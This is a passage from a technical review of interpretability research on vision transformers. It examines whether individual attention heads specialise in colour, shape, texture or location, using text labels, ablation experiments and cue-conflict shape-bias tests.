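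| Method of translation | Share of class names that match exactly | Average cosine distance from CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all parts | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with the penalty | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Their method did best, but on average fewer than two of the ten names stayed the same after translation. Exact matching is strict when there are 1,000 classes, many of them near-synonyms, so the real agreement is better than this. Translation can still make a part with a coherent role look like a mixture. In one published example, the names for a part in DeiT's own space all concern interiors and furniture, such as "wardrobe", "desk" and "dining table". After translation, the list still includes "dining table" and "bathtub", but also "snorkel", "red wolf" and "Norwich Terrier".

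### Scoring every part for every feature

To score a part for a feature, Balasubramanian and colleagues turned the feature's list of phrases, such as "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern", into a set of directions b at right angles to each other. They then calculated

score = average over b of corr(fᵢ(cᵢ) · b, z · b)

Here z is the whole representation, and corr is the correlation over the ImageNet validation photographs. A part scores high for pattern if its output rises and falls with the whole representation along the pattern directions.

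The score ignores the size of a contribution. Suppose the whole representation has values of 4, 0 and −4 along a direction for three images. A head that writes 2, 0 and −2 supplies half of this, and one that writes 0.02, 0 and −0.02 supplies half a percent, but both have a correlation of 1. Some parts that appear to share a feature may therefore add very little to it.

Features can also overlap. The algorithm makes the directions within a feature independent of each other, but not of the directions in other features, so "green color" and "forest" may share a direction. A head that tracks green could then score for both colour and location.

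Balasubramanian and colleagues checked the score against a measure of how well each part alone reproduces CLIP's similarity between images and phrases. They ranked the parts for each feature under both measures and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They also ranked the features for each part.

| Model | Parts ranked for colour | For texture | For shape | For location | Average over seven features | Features ranked for each part |
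|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.679 | 0.563 | 0.764 | 0.818 | 0.684 | 0.531 |
| DINO | 0.663 | 0.657 | 0.706 | 0.833 | 0.723 | 0.714 |
| DINOv2 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 0.510 | 0.857 | 0.703 | 0.716 |
| Swin | 0.795 | 0.720 | 0.739 | 0.912 | 0.801 | 0.628 |
| MaxViT | 0.872 | 0.832 | 0.797 | 0.901 | 0.849 | 0.681 |

The two measures agree well about which parts matter for location, and less well for texture. The last column is the most important for labelling a head, because it shows their agreement on which feature a given part represents best. In DeiT, Swin and MaxViT, this agreement is clearly lower than their agreement on which parts matter for a given feature. Both measures use the same translated contributions and phrases, so even a perfect correlation between them would not show that the translation is accurate.

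Image searches showed that many parts of DeiT can carry the same feature. Balasubramanian and colleagues sorted the parts by their location score and used them in groups of three to search for pictures of forests and beaches. The results became less relevant further down the list, but searches with a large fraction of the parts returned suitable pictures.

Balasubramanian and colleagues could still find parts that favoured one feature over the others. For each feature, they selected the parts whose score for it exceeded their score for every other feature by the widest margin, then searched for images that produced similar outputs in those parts. For a handbag with a leopard print, the parts for pattern retrieved leopards, while those for fabric retrieved bags of similar glossy material. Because this search took place in the model's own space, they argue that the specialisation exists in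 the model and does not come from the translation. But they used the translation to choose the parts, and they adjusted the number of parts for each image, typically to about three in the smaller models and nine in Swin and MaxViT. The examples show that a suitable set of parts often exists for a feature, but not that a fixed set handles it for all images.

Basile and colleagues later tested the score independently. They kept only 5% of the 384 heads in a large CLIP model, about 19 heads, and discarded everything else, including the MLP terms. Average accuracy over ten datasets was 71% when they chose heads without any text, by how closely their output followed the whole representation, and 73% when they applied the score with each dataset's class names as phrases. Random heads gave 33%, and the full model gave 70%. Most of the benefit therefore came from picking heads that follow the overall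 output. The phrases added a lot only for the two sets of digit images, where accuracy rose from 74% to 84% and from 48% to 57%.

### Units smaller than a head

If most heads carry several features, a smaller unit might be easier to label. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* tests this on a version of CLIP with a convolutional network followed by a single attention layer. The paper argues that this layer has too few heads for all the concepts CLIP learns, so each head must represent more than one. It then splits the output by neuron-head pair.

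The contribution of a pair is

r(n, h) = Σᵢ a(h, i) z(n, i) w(n, h)

where a(h, i) is the attention that head h pays to position i, z(n, i) is the activity of neuron n there, and w(n, h) is a fixed vector. The attention and the activity are single numbers, so a pair always writes along the same direction, and only the amount changes from image to image. The paper reports that representing each pair by one direction leaves ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, which follows from this formula. Whole neurons, summed over all heads, need more. One direction per neuron gives 66.9%, and four give 70.0%.

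A head can write in one direction without having a single meaning. One head's best descriptions are "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", which have little in common. A neuron paired with it responds to butterflies, wings and kites, and the pair responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. The pair is therefore easier to interpret than the head. But some of the images that activate the pair most are unrelated, and its text description omits the clothing because its direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing".

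The argument about the number of heads is reasonable, but the paper does not measure how many concepts each head carries. The argument also does not rule out branch specialisation. A head that represents 26 letters carries many concepts of one type, and there are far fewer types (such as colour, shape and texture) than heads. Specialisation by type would fail only if heads mixed concepts of different types, as the head above seems to do.

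Basile and colleagues found a similar advantage for smaller units in ViTs. In the large CLIP model, training one weight per head for each task raised average accuracy over the same ten datasets from 70% to 84%. Training one weight per strong principal component inside the heads raised it to 91%. This suggests that the same head often contains both useful and unhelpful information. However, part of the gain may come from the second method having about 13,200 weights to adjust instead of 384.

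### Captions that repeat

A list of phrases at least shows when a head is a mixture. *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* (Lu et al., 2026) instead gives each head a one-sentence caption summarising what it responds to most strongly. It provides captions for all 48 heads in the last four layers of a ViT-B version of CLIP, and for heads in DeiT and Swin.

Some captions are specific. In layer 8 of the CLIP model, one head favours heart shapes and another favours circular shapes. In layer 11, the last layer, one head favours numbers and another favours letters. Number and letter heads also appear in the last two layers of the larger CLIP model that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also places letter-reading heads in late layers. Reading letters is therefore one of the better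 candidates for a role that recurs across models.

The captions for colour are much less distinct. In layer 10, the captions for heads 4, 6, 8 and 11 all describe vibrant colours that are varied or contrasting. Across the four layers, 18 of the 48 captions mention vivid colour or strong contrast, with four or five in every layer. If the captions are accurate, colour is spread over more than a third of these heads.

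Similar captions do not prove that heads do the same thing. One head might separate red from blue and another saturated from pale, and "vibrant and contrasting colors" would fit both. Vivid images might also produce strong responses in many heads for reasons unrelated to what those heads do. The captions for DeiT and Swin show another weakness of using a single sentence, since many join several subjects, such as "man made objects together with relaxed human or animal subjects".

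The captions also differ from earlier labels. Ma and colleagues included a shape head among their examples from the last layer of a 12-layer CLIP model, but none of Lu and colleagues' twelve captions for the last layer of their 12-layer CLIP model mentions shape. The models may have had different weights, in which case the shape role moved between training runs, or the two labelling methods may produce different descriptions of similar heads.

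Comparing the outputs directly would show whether the four colour heads in layer 10 are duplicates. Researchers could show the model the same objects in many colours and measure the directions in which each head's output changes. Duplicate heads would write along the same directions and respond to the same changes of hue, while heads that divide colour between them would respond to different changes. The size of each response would also show how much of the model's direct colour signal comes from each head, which captions and correlation scores cannot show.

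## Removing heads and measuring the damage

A text label describes what a head writes, but the model may not use that information. For example, a head could write clear information about colour that never affects the model's answers. Researchers can test whether a head matters by removing it and measuring how the model's performance changes. Three research groups have removed parts linked to location or background from vision transformers, and each time the models performed better on images with misleading backgrounds. These results are good evidence that CLIP's location heads do something close to what their labels suggest, but they reveal little about heads labelled with colour, shape or texture.

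### Two ways to remove a head

Researchers can apply mean ablation in two ways. In direct ablation, they let the model run normally and then change only the final sum:

z′ = z − a(l, h) + ā(l, h)

Here a(l, h) is the head's contribution to this image's class token and ā(l, h) is its average contribution over many images. Every later part of the model still receives the head's original output. Whole-pass ablation instead puts the average into the residual stream as soon as the head has run, so all later layers receive the altered stream.

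The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose head A writes 3 units of location information for an image, compared with an average of 1, and a later head B also writes location information. B might pass on half of whatever A wrote, or it might add enough to bring the total to 4.

| What head B does | Intact model | Direct ablation of A | Whole-pass ablation of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on half of A's output | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
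| Tops the total up to 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

In the first case, direct ablation underestimates the importance of A because it leaves B's copy in place. In the second, whole-pass ablation makes A look useless, although A normally supplies most of the information. *Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) cites a study of this kind of self-repair in language models. If whole-pass ablation does no damage, the head may be idle or have a backup, and the result alone doesn't show which.

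Gandelsman et al. and Balasubramanian et al. both used direct ablation and left indirect effects to future work, so their results show more about how the final representation divides among the heads than about how the model computes it.

The replacement value also matters. If a head pushes every image slightly towards "waterbird", replacing its output with zero removes that push and shifts all the answers towards "landbird". Replacing the output with its average keeps the push. Gandelsman and colleagues describe their bird experiment as mean ablation in the main text but as zeroing in an appendix caption.

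### Birds on misleading backgrounds

All three teams used Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds from one photograph onto the background of another. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. A model that relies on the background will do badly on landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

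The groups used different methods to choose what to remove. Gandelsman and colleagues read each head's text descriptions and removed every head they had marked as a location head. Balasubramanian and colleagues used their feature scores to pick ten parts of each model that tracked location but not birds. *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* reports removing "interfering" heads, which tend to respond to the background.

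| Study | Model | Worst-group accuracy, intact | After removing random heads | After removing the chosen parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% (best of 5) | 57.5% |
| | CLIP ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% (best of 5) | 72.9% |
| | CLIP ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% (best of 5) | 43.3% |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B | 50.7% | Not in main results | 74.4% |
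| | DeiT | 73.3% | Not in main results | 81.5% |
| | DINO | 80.0% | Not in main results | 91.1% |
| | DINOv2 | 96.7% | Not in main results | 97.8% |
| | Swin | 83.4% | Not in main results | 87.1% |
| | MaxViT | 77.7% | Not in main results | 81.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B | 47.0% | 49.9% (mean of 5) | 60.1% |

Every targeted removal helped, but removing random heads also helped in three of the four comparisons, perhaps because many heads carry some information about the background. Balasubramanian and colleagues report no random control in their main results, so removing any ten parts might have produced some of their gains too.

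Lu and colleagues' control is the most informative because they report how much its results varied. The standard deviation across random removals was 2.5 points, and removing the interfering heads did about four standard deviations better than the random average. Gandelsman and colleagues used a stricter comparison, the best of five random trials. Their location heads beat it by 15.2 points in ViT-L, but only by 5.2 in ViT-B and 6.3 in ViT-H.

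Gandelsman and colleagues do not report how many location heads they removed or which layers the ten random heads came from. If they drew from all 384 heads of ViT-L, on average fewer than two of the ten would come from the last four layers, which make most of the direct contributions. A fairer control would draw the random heads from the same layers as the location heads.

The rise in worst-group accuracy is unlikely to come from the model answering "landbird" more often, because that would have helped one of the mismatched groups and hurt the other. In ViT-L, accuracy rose for both landbirds on water, the worst group, and waterbirds on land, which went from 66.2% to 77.8%. Accuracy on matching backgrounds changed by no more than a point.

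The difference in accuracy between matching and mismatched backgrounds measures reliance on the background more directly. The table gives this difference for each kind of bird, calculated from Gandelsman and colleagues' results.

| Model | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | Landbirds, before | Landbirds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B | 22.6 points | −1.1 points | 50.5 points | 36.8 points |
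| CLIP ViT-L | 26.9 points | 14.3 points | 47.1 points | 22.0 points |
| CLIP ViT-H | 32.6 points | 19.0 points | 25.4 points | 10.1 points |

The difference shrank in all six cases, including ViT-H, where the gain in worst-group accuracy looks small. But it disappeared in only one case, so other parts of the model must still supply information about the background.

The results of Balasubramanian and colleagues also suggest that location is more widely spread in some models than in others. Removing ten parts eliminated about half of the worst-group errors in CLIP and DINO, about a third in DeiT and DINOv2, and about a fifth in Swin and MaxViT. However, ten parts is a smaller share of the 134 analysed in Swin and the 156 in MaxViT than of the 65 in each of DeiT, DINO and DINOv2. Removing the same proportion from each model would give a better comparison.

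### Location as a feature or as a region

These experiments concern the background of a scene, not edges, shapes or textures. They also do not establish whether the heads specialise in features typical of places, such as water and trees, or collect information about whatever surrounds the main object. Only the first would be specialisation by feature type, but removing either kind of head would have much the same effect, because both would carry information about the background of a Waterbirds image.

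The labels favour the first explanation, since they name places and scenes. This explanation could be tested by showing the model a bird-shaped patch of sea on a plain grey background. A head that detects water should respond to the patch, while one that detects backgrounds should respond mostly to the grey.

Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *CIGMA*, measure the same contrast more precisely. They use Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much a model's predictions change when an image's foreground or background is altered. The divergence is 0 for identical predictions and at most log 2, or about 0.69. From the foreground and background values they calculate a Background Influence Ratio. This ratio can distinguish heads that rely on the background from heads that rely on the object, but a head for fur and a head for the outline of a dog would both count as foreground heads.

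### Expert, collaborating, interfering and redundant heads

Lu and colleagues place the interfering heads in a wider scheme with four relations:

- Expert heads respond strongly to the parts of an image that matter for a task, such as letters or the outline of an object. An Expert Coefficient scores each head for a task. Lu and colleagues plot it for handwritten digits across the last four layers of two CLIP models.
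- Collaborating heads attend to complementary regions. In one example, one group of heads covers a dog's ears and another covers its eyes, and together they cover the dog's face more completely.
- Interfering heads respond to trees, grass or other surroundings that do not help with the task. Removing them from ViT-B also raised average accuracy on Waterbirds, from 76.6% to 83.3%, against 76.2% for random heads.
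- Redundant heads attend to regions that other heads already cover. Removing them barely changed the model's attention maps, whereas removing the same number of random heads visibly distorted them.

The supplement to the paper reports accuracy after removal only for interfering heads. For expert and collaborating heads, it presents attention maps, which show where heads read but not what they copy. The evidence for redundant heads has the same problem, since two heads could read from the same patch but copy different features.

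Which of the four types a head belongs to also depends on the task. A head that responds to trees interferes with naming a bird, but could be an expert at recognising forests. Calling it an interfering head therefore doesn't identify the feature it handles.

### Inverting colour heads in a language model

*Head Pursuit* does target colour, but it alters heads in the part of a multimodal model that generates text. In LLaVA-NeXT, a vision encoder turns an image into tokens and a language model uses them to write a caption. The researchers ranked the language model's heads by how much of the variation in each head's output could be explained by directions for colour words. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' output.

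Reversing 16 heads almost eliminated colour words from captions of Flickr30k photographs, so "a pink sweater" became "a sweater". A standard score of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. The same procedure worked for words about sentiment and quantity. Multiplying the output of 32 selected heads by five instead made words of the chosen type more than 60% more frequent.

Reversing a head's output is a stronger intervention than removing it. If the colour signal has a strength of 5 and the chosen heads supply 3 of it, removing their output leaves 2, while reversing it leaves −1. Reversal could therefore make colour words disappear even if the other heads supplied enough colour information to produce them. The result shows that the chosen heads can control the use of colour words, but not that the model depends on those heads to recognise colour.

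A second experiment tested selectivity better by comparing several tasks. The researchers chose 16 heads for each of six image datasets and measured how reversing them affected accuracy on every dataset. Reversing the heads chosen for one digit dataset also reduced accuracy on the other digit dataset and on a dataset of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. The two datasets of satellite and aerial images also shared many heads. In general, reversing heads did more damage on datasets similar to the one used to choose them.

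This is the closest these studies come to a double dissociation, in this case between reading numbers and recognising land use. However, the researchers chose the heads using the words for each dataset's classes, so the heads may specialise in producing groups of words rather than in processing visual features. Textures were also an exception, because reversing 16 heads had little effect on performance on a texture dataset, while reversing 32 did substantial damage. The researchers take this as a hint of greater redundancy.

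### How many heads a model can lose

According to *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023), two studies from 2019 pruned heads from language transformers and found many of them redundant. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) offers a partial explanation. Trained heads tend to compute their attention patterns from shared features, which makes many of their query and key dimensions redundant. If several heads use the same information to compute their attention patterns, removing one may have little effect.

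This makes it risky to remove one head at a time. An expert who tried Li and colleagues' visual tool for ViTs at first concluded that only three heads mattered for one prediction. Li and colleagues call this misleading, because the tool removed each head separately and ignored how heads depend on one another.

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by removing many heads at once. They studied four video transformers, each with 384 heads, using whole-pass mean ablation. In each of 3,000 trials, they removed a random quarter of the heads and recorded the loss of accuracy D. The importance of a head is the average loss over all the trials that included it:

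I(h) = (1/N_h) Σ D(S), summed over the sets S that contain h

N_h is the number of such trials, about 750 for each head. Each loss also depends on the other 95 heads in the set, but these vary from trial to trial, so their effects largely average out.

In V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting features of videos, removing the less important half of the heads barely affected performance on four tasks: recognising an action, recognising a musical instrument activity, judging whether an object moves left or right, and judging whether an action succeeds. When the most important heads were removed first, accuracy on all four tasks fell quickly.

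Yang and colleagues ranked the heads using only the action task, but the top quarter also mattered for the other tasks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they removed these 96 heads.

| Model | Action | Instrument | Direction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | −34.3 | −30.6 | −31.1 | −19.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −27.9 | −26.6 | −20.7 | −16.1 |
| VideoMAE | −25.7 | −51.6 | −10.0 | −11.8 |
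| VideoMAE V2 | −23.9 | −11.1 | −8.9 | −6.1 |

These results show why a removal experiment needs a second task. In VideoMAE, removing these 96 heads did twice as much damage to recognising instrument activities as to recognising actions. Anyone who tested only the action task would have missed this and might have called them "action heads". When Yang and colleagues ranked the heads separately for instrument activities, the new top quarter shared between 34 and 57 heads with the old one, depending on the model, compared with 24 expected by chance. Many heads are therefore important in general, and a drop in accuracy after removing them is weak evidence of which features they handle.

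The figures probably understate how much the original models rely on these heads, because Yang and colleagues trained a new linear classifier after every removal. The new classifier could adapt to the missing heads, so the figures measure how much usable information remained.

A head's importance also depends on what comes after it. When Yang and colleagues switched off the MLP block in a layer, the importance ranking of that layer's heads changed substantially. In another experiment, they kept only the less important half of V-JEPA's heads and retrained only the MLP blocks, which partly restored accuracy. The remaining heads must have carried useful information that the MLP blocks had not been using. A head can therefore contain a feature without being necessary, which is one reason why a head's label may not match the effect of removing it.

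Groups of heads can matter more than the importance of their members suggests. Removing the quarter of V-JEPA's heads with the shortest spatial attention distance lowered the score on the action task by 43.6 points, while removing the quarter with the highest individual importance lowered it by 34.3. Some of these local heads behave rather like convolutional filters. In images, Li and colleagues found that removing a single head that attends to a neighbouring patch barely changed the prediction. The video result suggests that a model may need such heads as a group even if it can do without any one of them.

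Yang and colleagues then gave the removed local heads fixed attention weights that depended only on the distance and direction between tokens. This recovered 56% of the loss, compared with 27% when they did the same for the most important heads. Much of what local heads contribute therefore comes from reading at fixed offsets. But the local heads still copied whatever was in the video, so the experiment does not show that they specialise in a particular feature.

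Training seems to affect redundancy as well. Balasubramanian and colleagues removed the direct contributions of whole layers, starting with the last, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy quickly fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, which were not trained on ImageNet. In DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, which were trained on it, accuracy reached zero only after they had removed more than half of the layers. MaxViT lost little accuracy even without its last four. If removing a suspected shape head from one of these four models had no effect, another layer might be supplying the same information.

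### The missing test for colour, shape and texture

None of the vision transformer experiments described above removes colour, shape or texture heads and compares the effect on a matched task, and none shows a double dissociation between such features. The CLIP labels would be a good starting point for such an experiment, since they already include several colour heads and a shape head in ViT-L.

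Researchers could show the model artificial objects in which colour and shape vary independently, and ask it to identify each property. They would first make the two tasks about equally difficult, then remove the colour heads and the shape heads in turn. Invented results show what to look for:

| Heads removed | Loss on colour, if heads are specialised | Loss on shape, if heads are specialised | Loss on colour, if some heads just matter more | Loss on shape, if some heads just matter more |
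|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour heads | 30 points | 2 points | 30 points | 25 points |
| Shape heads | 3 points | 25 points | 5 points | 4 points |

Only the first pair of columns shows a double dissociation. In the second pair, the colour heads matter for both tasks, much like the most important heads in V-JEPA. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers would show how much damage to expect regardless of which heads are removed.

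The experiment should use both kinds of ablation. If removing the colour heads reduced colour accuracy under direct ablation but not under whole-pass ablation, later layers would probably be compensating. If neither kind reduced accuracy, researchers would have to remove larger groups of heads before ruling out specialisation, since many heads may carry colour. They could remove heads cumulatively, starting with the highest colour scores, and track accuracy on both colour and shape. If colour is concentrated in a few heads, colour accuracy should fall sharply at first while shape accuracy holds steady. If colour is spread across the layers, both should decline gradually, much as they would if heads were removed at random.

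## Shape against texture in behavioural tests

To compare the effects of removing shape heads and texture heads, researchers need a task on which shape and texture lead to different answers. Since 2018, they have had one that uses pictures combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. ViTs tend to follow shape more often than older convolutional networks do, though less often than people. But these tests usually score the whole model, which does not show whether different parts handle shape and texture.

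### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the test images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. In their best-known example, elephant skin fills the outline of a cat. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 textures to produce 1,280 images from 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and car. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Networks classified the same images.

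The result is a single number:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of answers that match the image's shape, and N_texture is the number that match its texture. Answers that match neither don't count. Researchers leave out 80 of the images because their shape and texture belong to the same category. Suppose a model picks the shape for 480 of the remaining 1,200 images, the texture for 320 and something else for 400. Its shape bias is 480/800, or 60%. A model that picks the shape 60 times, the texture 40 times and something else 1,100 times also scores 60%, although it barely recognises either. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* and add that a model's score can rise simply because it has become worse at recognising texture.

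People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among networks trained on ImageNet, AlexNet scored 42.9%, InceptionV1 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. AlexNet and InceptionV1 have built-in branches, but the four networks differ in too many other ways to attribute the higher scores to branching. The training data had a large effect. Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, and its shape bias was 81%. In that dataset, each photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helps to identify the object.

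### Scores for vision transformers

Several groups reported that ViTs favoured shape more than convolutional networks did. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, found this when they compared four ViTs with a ResNet. The ViTs also tended to fail on the same images as people, but the ResNet was closer to people in which categories it mixed up. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, found a higher shape bias in a small DeiT than in a ResNet-50 of similar size. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) reported that shape bias increased with model size and patch size.

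More recent figures are available for CLIP models and for systems built on them.

| Model | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | About 60% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 60% |
| Vision-language models answering multiple-choice questions | 52.9% to 73.8% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 99% |
| People | 96% |

The figures for CLIP ViT-L/14 and the vision-language models come from *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024). Those for OpenCLIP and Imagen come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026). The two CLIP encoders date from 2021 and 2022, so newer encoders may score differently.

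The transformer design is probably not the main reason for CLIP's higher shape-bias score. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports a significant shape bias in CLIP models with convolutional encoders too. It also reports that the bias weakens after fine-tuning on ImageNet and is not always stronger in larger CLIP models.

The same model's shape bias also varies with how it is tested. Wolff and colleagues found that the OpenCLIP model's shape bias rose steadily as they blurred the test images more. They argue that Imagen scores so high largely because it shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. Gavrikov and colleagues moved a vision-language model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording of the question, with little effect on accuracy. They found that the vision encoders pass on both shape and texture, and that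 the language model then tends to suppress one of them.

### Why the score cannot locate a part

A model's answer depends on the total evidence for each category, and different sets of heads can produce the same total. Two invented models, each with 12 heads that contribute directly to the answer, show this for the cat with elephant skin. In the divided model, heads 1 to 6 each add 2 points to "cat" and heads 7 to 12 each add 1.5 points to "elephant". In the mixed model, every head adds 1 point to "cat" and 0.75 to "elephant". Both models give "cat" 12 points and "elephant" 9.

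| Heads kept | Divided model: cat | Divided model: elephant | Mixed model: cat | Mixed model: elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| 7 to 12 only | 0 | 9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 1 to 6 only | 12 | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

Both intact models answer "cat". If their totals match on every image, they have the same shape bias. Removing heads 1 to 6 distinguishes the models, because the divided model switches to "elephant" while the mixed model still answers "cat".

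Researchers could therefore run the cue-conflict test on a real ViT before and after removing the heads labelled as shape or texture heads. They would need to report shape and texture accuracy separately, because removing a texture head could raise the shape bias without making the model better at recognising shapes.

Researchers do not yet seem to have traced cue-conflict decisions to individual heads. The closest studies examine how a model separates an object from its background. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 vision encoders with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. The researchers trained the probes on natural images and tested them on images with randomly replaced textures. Most models' probes worked almost as well on the altered images, so the information they used came largely from shape. This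 information typically peaked in the middle layers, but the study does not show whether particular heads carry it.

In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) gave a ViT images of synthetic dart shapes with a region masked out. The model could complete the shape with either a convex or a concave outline. Its choice stayed ambiguous through the early and middle layers, then resolved abruptly in the later ones. Head 9 of layer 0 introduced a weak early bias towards the convex outline, and scaling down this one head shifted the model towards the concave one. But both options are shapes, so the experiment does not test whether the head handles shape separately from texture. Testing that would also require measuring how scaling down the head affects texture judgements.

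### A token trained to favour shape

Naseer and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a split between shape and texture inside one ViT. They wanted a model that recognised shapes without losing accuracy on ordinary photographs. A small DeiT trained directly on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 93%, close to the human level, but classified only 52.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

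The researchers therefore added a second summary token, the shape token, beside the class token. Their method adapts distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. In the standard version for DeiT, the class token learns from the correct labels and an extra distillation token learns from the teacher. Here the shape token learned from a ResNet-50 that favours shape because it was trained on Stylized-ImageNet. After training, the researchers could read a separate answer from each token.

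| Model | Training | Token | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | Stylized-ImageNet only | Class | 40.5% | 87% |
| DeiT-Tiny | Distillation | Class | 71.8% | 35% |
| DeiT-Tiny | Distillation | Shape | 63.4% | 44% |
| DeiT-Small | Stylized-ImageNet only | Class | 52.5% | 93% |
| DeiT-Small | Distillation | Class | 75.3% | 39% |
| DeiT-Small | Distillation | Shape | 67.7% | 47% |

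The shape token favoured shape more than the class token did, but only by 9 percentage points in the tiny model and 8 in the small one. Both shape tokens scored below 50%, so they still followed texture more often than shape. Their name describes how they were trained better than how they classify images. Naseer and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as high shape bias and high texture bias in one model.

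They also measured the cosine similarity between the two tokens, which was 0.35 in the tiny model and 0.68 in the small one, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 between the class and distillation tokens of ordinary distilled DeiTs. They take this to confirm that the tokens represent distinct features. The vectors do differ, but in the standard design each token has its own classifier, so two tokens could hold much the same information in different directions. The tiny model's tokens were also far less alike than the small model's, yet the gap in shape bias between the two tokens was almost the same in both models.

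The two tokens did about equally well when the researchers used each one's attention to outline objects in photographs. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap with the true outlines was 42.0 for the small model's class token and 42.4 for its shape token, compared with 29.2 for an ordinary DeiT of that size. The shape training therefore seems to have affected the class token too.

The researchers taught the model this split by giving the second token a teacher that favoured shape. The experiment shows that a ViT can learn to give two answers that weigh shape and texture differently, but not that ViTs develop such a split on their own. The two tokens also share the same heads and MLP blocks, as DINOv2's register and patch tokens do, so they are not branches.

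Researchers could still look for branches in these models by comparing the heads' direct contributions to each token. This would show whether the shape token gets most of its content from different heads than the class token does. If both tokens got their content from the same heads in similar proportions, they would differ without any division of labour between heads.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

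Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original result. Style transfer carries over colour and pieces of outline along with texture, so a "texture" answer may be based on those instead. The texture also fills the background, so it covers more of the image than the shape does. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) supports the point about backgrounds. Replacing the background texture with white raised shape bias in every model, and ViTs reached 70% to 80%.

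Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one feature at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 images from each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

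| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

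The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The ViT's results resemble those of the ResNet-50 trained with modern methods, which again suggests that the transformer design matters less than the early comparisons implied. CLIP's results were the closest to those of people.

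The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable than the comparison between models, because the alterations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each feature survived, with the original image scoring 1. The 6 by 6 shuffle left about 0.18 of the shape, while a nearly identical version of the smoothing filter left 0.52 of the texture. Part of the difference between 28% and 80% may therefore arise because more shape was removed than texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the features cannot be fully separated and that shuffling adds artificial block edges. They also note that some models may have trained on similarly altered images, which would make those models look less dependent on shape.

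Cue conflict measures which feature determines a model's answer when the two disagree, while suppression measures how much the model relies on a feature. A model that can recognise a cat equally well by its outline or its fur loses little accuracy when either is weakened, even if it has separate parts for each.

### Shape parts and texture parts

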